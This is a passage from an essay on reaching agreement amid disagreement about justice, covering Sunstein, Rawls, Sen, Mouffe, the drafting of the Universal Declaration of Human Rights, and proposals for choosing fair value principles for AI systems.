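Sunstein is most interested in agreement on decisions, because judges have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. They look for the narrowest reason for deciding a case, often a comparison with an earlier one, and turn to more general principles only if they have to. Deciding narrowly also shows some respect to the losing side. A court that rules against a libertarian taxpayer based on a statute's wording does not have to tell her that her conception of justice is mistaken.

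People who agree on one decision for different reasons may disagree on the next. Suppose two judges both protect a union from an employer's threats, one because unions keep the peace in industry and the other because workers have a right to organise. They will probably disagree when a union calls a strike that disrupts industry, so their first agreement gives employers and workers little help in predicting the second decision. People may also agree on an unjust decision and never examine it, because nobody asks for a deeper reason. Sunstein admits that these agreements have disadvantages and that courts sometimes need more general theories. His case for such agreements is strongest when a decision is urgent and people have already argued about the theory without success.

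### One set of principles with many grounds

Rawls thought that people in a society that respects freedom will always have different religions and philosophies, because even reasonable people weigh evidence and values differently. He called the sources of this disagreement the "burdens of judgment". In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that people could still accept the same principles for their main political and economic institutions, each for their own reasons.

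Rawls gave an example with three groups of citizens. The first supports freedom of conscience because its religion teaches toleration. The second follows a liberal philosophy like Kant's or Mill's, which values freedom in every part of life. The third has no wider theory and thinks political values such as fair cooperation normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. Rawls compared the principles they share to a theorem that people can derive from different premises.

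This consensus includes a shared but limited conception of justice. It covers the basic structure of a society, such as its constitution and economic system, so it would not decide who gets a flute. It also does not depend on any one account of the good life. Rawls built it from ideas that he thought were already familiar in democracies, such as that citizens are free and equal. He expected people to develop more than one political conception from these ideas, and welcomed the competition between them. Rawls gave up hope that everyone would, on reflection, accept one complete account of justice, but he still hoped they would accept a shared account of part of it.

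Rawls also thought that citizens who share principles of justice need common rules for weighing evidence, or they can't tell whether their institutions satisfy those principles. He considered an agreement on justice "worthless" without such rules, and proposed relying on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings.

### Is it only a truce?

In an overlapping consensus, as Rawls describes it, each group would go on supporting the shared principles even if it came to dominate the country. This was his reply to the suspicion that the citizens are only putting up with each other. He contrasted such a consensus with a treaty between hostile states, which each state keeps while doing so serves its interests and may break if it becomes stronger. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should suppress false religion, so an agreement to tolerate each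 other would have lasted only until one side could win.

This distinction is clear but hard to apply. Nobody can be sure what a minority would do with power before it has any, and its members may not know themselves. Motives can also change. Rawls suggested that people might accept toleration reluctantly at first, because the alternative is war, and come to value it after living with it for a generation or two. If so, a government can begin with a truce before everyone has the right motives.

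Rawls was unsure whether utilitarians could join the consensus. A strict utilitarian would support equal liberties only while they produced the most welfare, and might favour suppressing a small group if that made everyone else much happier. He hoped utilitarians could instead support a constitution as the best long-term means to welfare.

In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), John Rawls addressed the worry that his philosophy was "political" in the wrong way, meaning that he had adjusted his conception of justice to fit the views people already held. He answered that philosophers should first work out a conception of justice from the idea of fair cooperation, and only then ask whether people with different views could support it.

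### Who counts as reasonable?

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls limited the consensus to reasonable people, who are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, and who accept that the burdens of judgment lead honest people to disagree. Someone who wants the government to enforce the true religion does not qualify. Agreement on toleration among the rest is then less surprising, since Rawls has excluded many of the people who would reject it.

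A defender of Rawls can reply that his test leaves plenty of room for disagreement, since a libertarian and an egalitarian can both be reasonable. And an agreement that had to satisfy people who want to persecute their neighbours could not protect the neighbours. This is a good reason not to give persecutors a veto, but it makes the consensus narrower than an agreement among everyone. Reasonable people still disagree about taxes and property, as Waldron pointed out, so Rawls's principles may settle less than he hoped even among them.

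### Ranking without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen proposed that people compare the options open to them without first describing a perfectly just society. Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen thinks people can rank some options even if they cannot rank them all, and can weigh several considerations without a common scale.

Suppose a country forbids anyone to teach girls to read, and three citizens consider what to do about its schools:

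| Citizen | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equal funding for all schools | Basic public schools | Charity schools only | The present ban |
| Utilitarian | Basic public schools | Equal funding for all schools | Charity schools only | The present ban |
| Libertarian | Charity schools only | Basic public schools | Equal funding for all schools | The present ban |

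They disagree about every comparison between the other three policies, but all rank the ban last. The egalitarian objects that it treats girls as inferior, the utilitarian that it wastes their abilities, and the libertarian that it punishes teachers who have harmed nobody. They can therefore agree to repeal it, though they could still fail if each blocked any repeal that did not also introduce her favourite policy.

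Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but agrees that philosophers should spend more time on improvements people can make. One reason to keep the ideal is that, as the philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 2010, the better of two reforms may be the wrong one to choose if it makes a still better society harder to reach. For instance, if charity schools became popular with rich parents, those parents might later oppose a tax to fund public schools.

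Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, grants that a ranking of the available policies is enough to choose well between them, and asks whether it also matters if anything is simply just or unjust. It could matter to a family in the country that repealed the ban. A ranking would show that their laws are better than before, but not whether it is unjust that their daughter still has no school. *On Sen on comparative justice* adds that Sen never supplies the systematic theory of comparison he promised. Without one, his method works best for cases like the ban, where people with very different views reach the same verdict.

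### Keeping the argument going

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that consensus is the right goal. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she agrees with Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas that democracy is more than counting preferences, but thinks both misunderstand its main task. She defends agonism, the view that political conflict is permanent and can be healthy. She argues that democratic institutions should turn enemies into adversaries, who attack each other's ideas but not each other's right to defend them.

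In *Agonistics*, Mouffe (2013) writes that people must give up the search for "a consensus without exclusion", because any political order expresses relations of power. Her argument supports the complaint about Rawls's reasonable people. By calling their agreement reasonable, he may hide that somebody decided whom to leave out. An agonist would prefer that decision to be made openly, so that the excluded can fight it.

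Supporters of a school tax might win an election and collect the tax while their opponents campaign to repeal it. Neither side has to accept the other's definition of justice, but both have to accept elections, or at least prefer them to violence, so the agonist seems to need a consensus too. Mouffe partly accepts this. In her account, adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these words mean. Critics such as Andrew Knops reply that people who share that much might also reach agreement by argument, and that if they share less, it is unclear what would stop them from becoming enemies again. People can also disagree about how to run the contest, which raises the same regress as voting rules.

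Agonism also suits decisions that a later government can reverse, such as a tax, better than those it can't, such as an execution. People who disagree about whether the state may kill still need some rule while they disagree, and governments faced that problem when they tried to write a list of rights for the whole world.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, sent a questionnaire about human rights to philosophers, scientists and political leaders. Several dozen replied. Gandhi wrote that he had learned from his mother that people earn rights by doing their duty. The Chinese philosopher Chung-Shu Lo explained that earlier Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed human rights in the Western way, and that the Chinese term for "rights" was a modern translation.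 But he thought those thinkers had recognised the idea, for instance in the people's right to rebel against an oppressive ruler.

A committee of scholars studied the replies and concluded that people could agree on a list of rights despite their different philosophies. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who introduced the published collection, recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on such a list. They answered that "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one, but he saw that others were just as certain of theirs and thought they could all act on the same list.

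UNESCO's survey was weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it may seem. In *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale found that most of the surviving replies came from Europe and North America. The drafting commission also made little use of UNESCO's work.

On 10 December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Six of the abstaining countries were communist, including the Soviet Union, whose delegates complained that the text neglected national sovereignty and did too little to condemn fascism. South Africa, which was beginning to introduce apartheid, thought the list of rights went too far. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion. But Pakistan, also a mainly Muslim country, voted in favour, and its foreign minister, Zafrulla Khan, cited the Qur'an to defend that right.

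The vote did not measure what people around the world thought, because much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no delegates, and governments voted for their own reasons. In 1993, representatives of 171 states reaffirmed the Declaration at a conference in Vienna. This is better evidence that governments accept the list, although many of them violate it.

The American Anthropological Association had objected before the vote. In its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), written mostly by Melville Herskovits, the association argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. It added that scientists have no way to rank cultures and that values are relative to the culture they come from. It concluded that a declaration written only in terms of Western values could not apply to everyone.

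Julian Steward, another anthropologist, replied in 1948 that anyone who tolerates every culture must also tolerate those that conquer and oppress others. Another gap in the association's argument is that people from different cultures may still agree on a list of rights, each for reasons found in their own culture, even if nobody can rank those cultures from outside. The statement is more convincing as a warning about who was writing the list. In 1999, the association adopted its own declaration in support of human rights.

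### What does the right to life forbid?

Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone "the right to life, liberty and security of person". The governments that voted for it did not agree about whom the state may kill. During the drafting, the Soviet Union proposed abolishing the death penalty in peacetime, as it had done at home in 1947 and would undo in 1950. The other delegates voted the proposal down. Britain, France and the United States supported Article 3 and continued to execute people. The delegates also left out a Lebanese proposal to protect life from the moment of conception.

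The disagreement became clearer when governments wrote treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) lets countries that have kept the death penalty use it for "the most serious crimes". Some governments have counted drug trafficking among these, but the UN committee that monitors the treaty counts only crimes of intentional killing. In 1989, the General Assembly voted 59 to 26, with 48 abstentions, to adopt an additional treaty that requires countries that join it to abolish the death penalty. The United States, Egypt and Pakistan voted against it, though all three had voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

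Maritain's condition helps explain what happened. Governments could agree on a right to life if nobody asked why, but they left its application open. To decide what the right forbids, people need to know the reason for it, and their reasons differ. Someone who believes that all human life is sacred may conclude that the state must not kill a murderer. Someone who believes that rights come from a contract between citizens may conclude that a murderer might lose his by breaking it. Someone who values the right because it promotes welfare will want to know whether executions deter crime.

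This objection is serious, but it doesn't make thin principles useless. A government that murders journalists plainly violates Article 3, whichever justification one accepts. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein argues that abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" make it possible to write constitutions, and that people then need to agree on particular practices to live under them. A court can supply those agreements for one country. The world has no court with the same authority, so governments have had to come to agree on the death penalty one at a time. In December 2024, 130 states voted in the General Assembly for a moratorium on executions. A moratorium falls short of abolition, but the vote suggests that people can narrow a disagreement about a principle long after adopting it.

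### Fair principles for artificial intelligence

Designers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem when they decide whose values their systems should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that they should look for fair principles rather than try to identify the true ones. He doubts that any existing moral theory is completely right. Even if one were, its supporters could not convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it.

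Gabriel describes three ways to find fair principles:

1. **A global overlapping consensus.** Designers could start from human rights, for which scholars have found justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.
2. **A veil of ignorance.** People could ask which principles they would choose for AI from behind Rawls's veil. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and probably subject to human control. He is less sure what they would say about sharing its benefits, but they might insist that it help the worst-off.
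3. **Social choice.** Designers could add up people's views, or let people discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel prefers the democratic version, partly because voters are more likely to regard the result as legitimate.

People widely accept human rights against violence, but those rights only rule actions out and would not give an AI system goals to pursue. Rights to food or health care would give it more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so it is unclear how they apply to a machine.

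Gabriel also considers a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But he asks whether these words are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. Two companies may both promise fairness when one means only that its system is free of bias and the other means that poor people should share in the profits. The documents also came mostly from richer countries, with few from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel therefore thinks it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

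### Values for particular settings

Later proposals have moved further from a single list. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that an AI system's designers must be able to justify its behavior to everyone it affects, and that it is not enough for the system to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. They propose using fair processes to choose principles that can differ between settings, so a system that advises patients need not follow the same ones as a system that screens job applicants.

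Joel Leibo and colleagues go further in a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on values. Instead, they propose that AI systems learn what is appropriate in each setting, that communities adapt the systems to their own norms, and that many bodies share the work of governing the systems. This approach would not need a worldwide definition, much as neighbouring countries can have different speed limits.

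Two objections in Gabriel's 2020 paper still apply to this approach. A community's norms may be oppressive, and some of its members may need protection from them. AI may also be hard to divide by territory, as the internet has been. If a company in one country uses an AI system to decide on loans in another, somebody must choose whose norms it follows.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. The company says it generally uses words such as "good" and "wise" in their ordinary sense, without a special definition, and it leaves open whether there is one true ethics for everyone. This may work where ordinary speakers agree, but where they do not, someone still has to interpret "good" to decide what the model should do.

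### A map of six conceptions

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, do not try to remove the disagreement. They want researchers who design and study computer systems to say which conception of justice they are using. Following Gallie, they treat justice as an essentially contested concept, and compare six conceptions by asking what people are owed, who is owed it, and on what basis:

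| Conception | Basis | Recipients | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Achievement in a market | Individuals, usually in one society | Material goods |
| Socialism | Need, usually assessed collectively | Individuals, usually in one society | Material goods |
| Fundamental rights | Being human | Everyone | Rights, liberties and capabilities |
| Utilitarianism | Need, measured impersonally | Everyone | Well-being |
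| Communitarianism | Achievement by a community's standards | Members of the community | Well-being |
| Social justice | Needs that groups define for themselves | Members of particular groups | Rights, liberties and capabilities |

They then imagine how each conception would change COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. A capitalist version would put a price on release, as the American bail system already does. A socialist version would take into account who depends on the defendant, such as a single parent's child. An approach based on fundamental rights might rule out such a tool, because a defendant can contest an accusation but not a prediction about what she will do. A utilitarian would compare the harm of detention with the harm of release, which is closest to what COMPAS does. Communitarians would let the community set the standards, and advocates of social justice would let the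 groups that suffer most from the tool's errors help decide whether to use it at all.

Another of their cases is community networks that buy and distribute food. Organic ingredients cost more, and one pizza-maker switched to ordinary flour to keep prices down. Some networks charged richer members more so that poorer ones could afford to eat. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka argue that such choices involve conflicting conceptions of justice, although members had treated them as practical problems. Once members recognise the conflict, they can argue about it openly and decide together.

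The map is a limited guide to what people think. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka say that it covers only Western thought. It also deals with distributing goods. Many people think a just sentence depends on what the offender deserves for the crime, but none of the six conceptions directly addresses that. Some of the map's categories are also strained. For example, it groups fundamental rights with views based on achievement, although people have those rights simply because they are human.

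A food network that used the map would still have to decide which flour to buy. Its members could vote, try organic flour for a year, or let each person pay for what she prefers. They might find that they want the same flour for different reasons. If they still disagree, the losing side could at least ask for another vote.
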